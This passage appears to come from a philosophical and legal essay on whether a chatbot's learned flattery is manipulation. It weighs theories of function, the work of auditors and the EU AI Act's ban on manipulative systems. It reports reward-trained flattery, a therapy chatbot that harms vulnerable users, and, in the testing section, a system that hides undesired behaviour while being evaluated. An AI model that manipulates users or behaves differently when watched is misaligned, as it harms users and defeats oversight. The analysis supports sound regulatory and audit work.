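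How much a company is to blame depends more on its decisions than on the model's training as such. Suppose one company rewarded long conversations after its engineers had warned that this would produce flattery. Another company obtained a copy of the weights, tested it carefully and missed the problem. The flattery has the same etiological function in both products, but the company that ignored the warning is more to blame. Gervais and Nay likewise attribute an AI system's conduct to people and companies, through existing doctrines such as an employer's liability for its employees. Training records still help in assigning blame, because they may show what the company knew.

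Could the model itself deserve blame? Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agents must acquire control of their behaviour by learning. One example is a simple program that must block an attacker who announces each move with an arrow. The program doesn't know at first what the arrows mean, and it learns this because successful blocks earn rewards. On this view, the teacher may have a kind of control that its chance duplicate lacks. But Räz's thin notion of agency requires no reasons or intentions, and blame requires much more. We can blame the company without deciding whether the model meets that higher standard.

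### What an auditor can find out

To establish that flattery has an etiological function, an auditor has to show that flattering answers received more reward than plain ones and became more common for that reason. Showing that the company rewarded long conversations isn't enough. She needs the reward rule, a sample of scored answers, and versions of the model from before and after the training. For a distilled student, she also needs to know which model supplied the answers it was trained on, and she needs the same records for that model.

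The law sometimes helps with this. Under the European Union's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, if another company takes over as provider of a high-risk version of an AI system, the original provider must supply technical documentation and information about known failures, and give reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Most chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, so an auditor investigating flattery will often have to depend on voluntary disclosure.

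Evidence about present tendencies is easier to collect, and an auditor who doubts a result can repeat the test. She can give half the users a plainer version of the chatbot and compare how long people stay, what they come to believe and what they decide. The propensity theory also requires her to find out how the company would respond to these effects when it next decides whether to keep the habit. The deployment view requires evidence of the company's stated purposes and the measures of success that its managers actually follow.

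Behavioural tests can miss manipulation that affects only a few people. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in the vulnerable 2% of its simulated users. If 2% of real users are vulnerable, a random sample of n users has a 0.98ⁿ chance of including none of them, which is 67% for 20 users and 13% for 100. Knowing that the company had trained its chatbot on users' approval would give an auditor a reason to deliberately look for vulnerable users.

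Testing a system may also change its behaviour. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describes a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Observing the product in ordinary use reduces this problem, but users may then suffer the harm the auditor hoped to prevent.

### An open-weight model of unknown origin

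Suppose someone publishes a model's weights under a pseudonym and doesn't say how it was made. Anyone can run the model, so an auditor can measure how often it flatters people and how this affects them. She can also fine-tune a plainer version for comparison.

The weights may reveal something about the model's ancestry. If long stretches of them match a known model's, chance is not a serious explanation, so one model must derive from the other or both from a common source. But the match doesn't show which came first or what behavior was rewarded in training. If nothing matches, the model could still have been distilled from the known one.

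Behaviour provides weaker clues. Suppose the model pays more compliments when users are about to leave. Suppose also that 60% of models with an ancestor rewarded for long conversations do this, compared with 20% of other models. If the auditor had thought the two kinds of origin equally likely, the probability of a rewarded ancestor is now

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

These figures are invented, and she would have to study models of known origin to estimate real ones. Even then, the pattern wouldn't show whether developers had rewarded this model or only its teacher. If copying passes on functions, she doesn't need to know which, because a rewarded ancestor is enough to give this model's behavior its function.

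The published file has no single function on the propensity theory, because a companion app and a code-review tool might both use it. The publisher may have built the file for a purpose, but the auditor doesn't know that purpose. Under the propensity or deployment view, she can judge only a particular product, which is also where the flattery affects people.

### Whether both kinds of function are legitimate

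There may be no need to choose between history and present tendency, since they serve different purposes. Millikan takes this view of her own functions and those Robert Cummins described, which are the roles parts play in a larger system. Her functions help explain why a thing is there, while Cummins's help explain how a system works. She calls both "equally legitimate" and thinks it pointless to argue about which analysis of the word "function" is correct.

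On Cummins's account, the investigator chooses which capacity of the larger system to explain. Millikan points out that one could analyse a washing machine for its capacity to clean clothes, rattle the dishes or warm the room. One would also have to specify which conditions and inputs count, such as a level floor and no buckets of hot water from above. The machine doesn't determine any of these choices. Clouds have the Cummins function of producing rain in the system that refills lakes and rivers, although that is not their purpose.

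Cummins functions are useful for finding out how a chatbot's flattery works, but too many effects qualify as Cummins functions for them to define manipulation. If an investigator chose to analyse how a dinner party can lead to a relapse, the stranger's face would have the function of tempting Daniel to drink, which is a case the appeal to function was supposed to exclude. The propensity theory is stricter because it counts only effects that help the trait or its bearer survive, so someone can accept Cummins functions without accepting propensity functions. Millikan argues that dispositions cannot replace history as the source of a thing's purposes.

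A pluralist could still go further than Millikan and accept propensity functions as another legitimate kind. On this view, the chance duplicate's flattery is manipulative in the propensity sense but not in the etiological sense. This is harmless for the engineer and the regulator, who want to know different things. But a woman who has lost her savings and asks whether the chatbot manipulated her is making a complaint, and the pluralist hasn't told her whether it is justified.

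Pluralism about functions therefore splits the question about manipulation into one question for each kind of function, and we still need to decide which kind matters for which purpose. For complaints like hers, present tendency seems the better choice, particularly if moral concern follows the role a thing plays, as Papineau suggests. Her complaint about the flattery doesn't seem to depend on the history behind it. She may also resent being the target of a process that worked by exploiting people, which a chance duplicate never went through, but that would justify a further complaint against whoever ran the process.

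### The European Union's rule

A legislature can't leave the question divided, because authorities have to decide whether to act. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulative systems, and the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, gives 2 February 2025 as the date from which the ban has applied. The European Commission divides the rule into four conditions, all of which must hold:

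1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

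The July 2026 amendment left this rule unchanged but added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these new rules if such output is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks them if the system's design, training or capabilities make the output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and its safeguards are inadequate. The first condition resembles a deployment function, and the second resembles a present tendency.

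In the older rule, the words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to intend the distortion. The EU AI Act's Recital 29 adds that nobody has to intend the harm either. The European Commission applies the word "purposefully" to techniques that are designed to undermine people's autonomy or that "objectively aim" to do so, and it states that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". Such a system may have learned manipulation from training data that contained many instances of it, which could cover a student trained on the teacher's answers. It may also have learned manipulation because manipulative answers earned approval in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which closely resembles the teacher's case.

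An etiological theorist may welcome these examples, but the Commission does not require such a history. To meet the effect requirement, the techniques need only be capable of materially distorting behaviour, judged by scientific methods and by what is known about the system's influence in real life. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads them to exercise without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no adequate precautions, the ban applies whatever the provider intended. Authorities usually consider an average member of the affected group, but they may consider particular individuals if the manipulation is personalised, which would help in a case like that of the vulnerable 2%.

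History may matter more for an exception in the Commission's guidelines, which would not count manipulative behaviour as purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The guidelines don't define "incidental". On an etiological reading, flattery that arose as a side effect of other training is incidental however regularly it misleads people. On a reading based on present tendencies, incidental behaviour would be occasional or unpredictable, so regular flattery would not qualify. The second reading fits the Commission's emphasis on preventing harm. But the first may fit better with the Commission's view that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

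The rule as a whole matches neither theory of function. Its test of effects is closer to the propensity theory, but it doesn't depend on whether distorting people's behaviour helps the habit to survive. A flattering tutor that a charity will soon switch off could break the rule if it was likely to cause significant harm. The objectives covered by the rule can be purposes of the provider or deployer, as in the deployment view, or implicit objectives of the system itself, which might come from training. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

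Missing training records would not protect a company that builds a companion app on an open-weight model of unknown origin. The AI Act's ban covers using a system as well as supplying it, and the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices. If the app's flattery is likely to make users sign away their savings, the company cannot defend itself merely by saying it doesn't know where the model learned to flatter.
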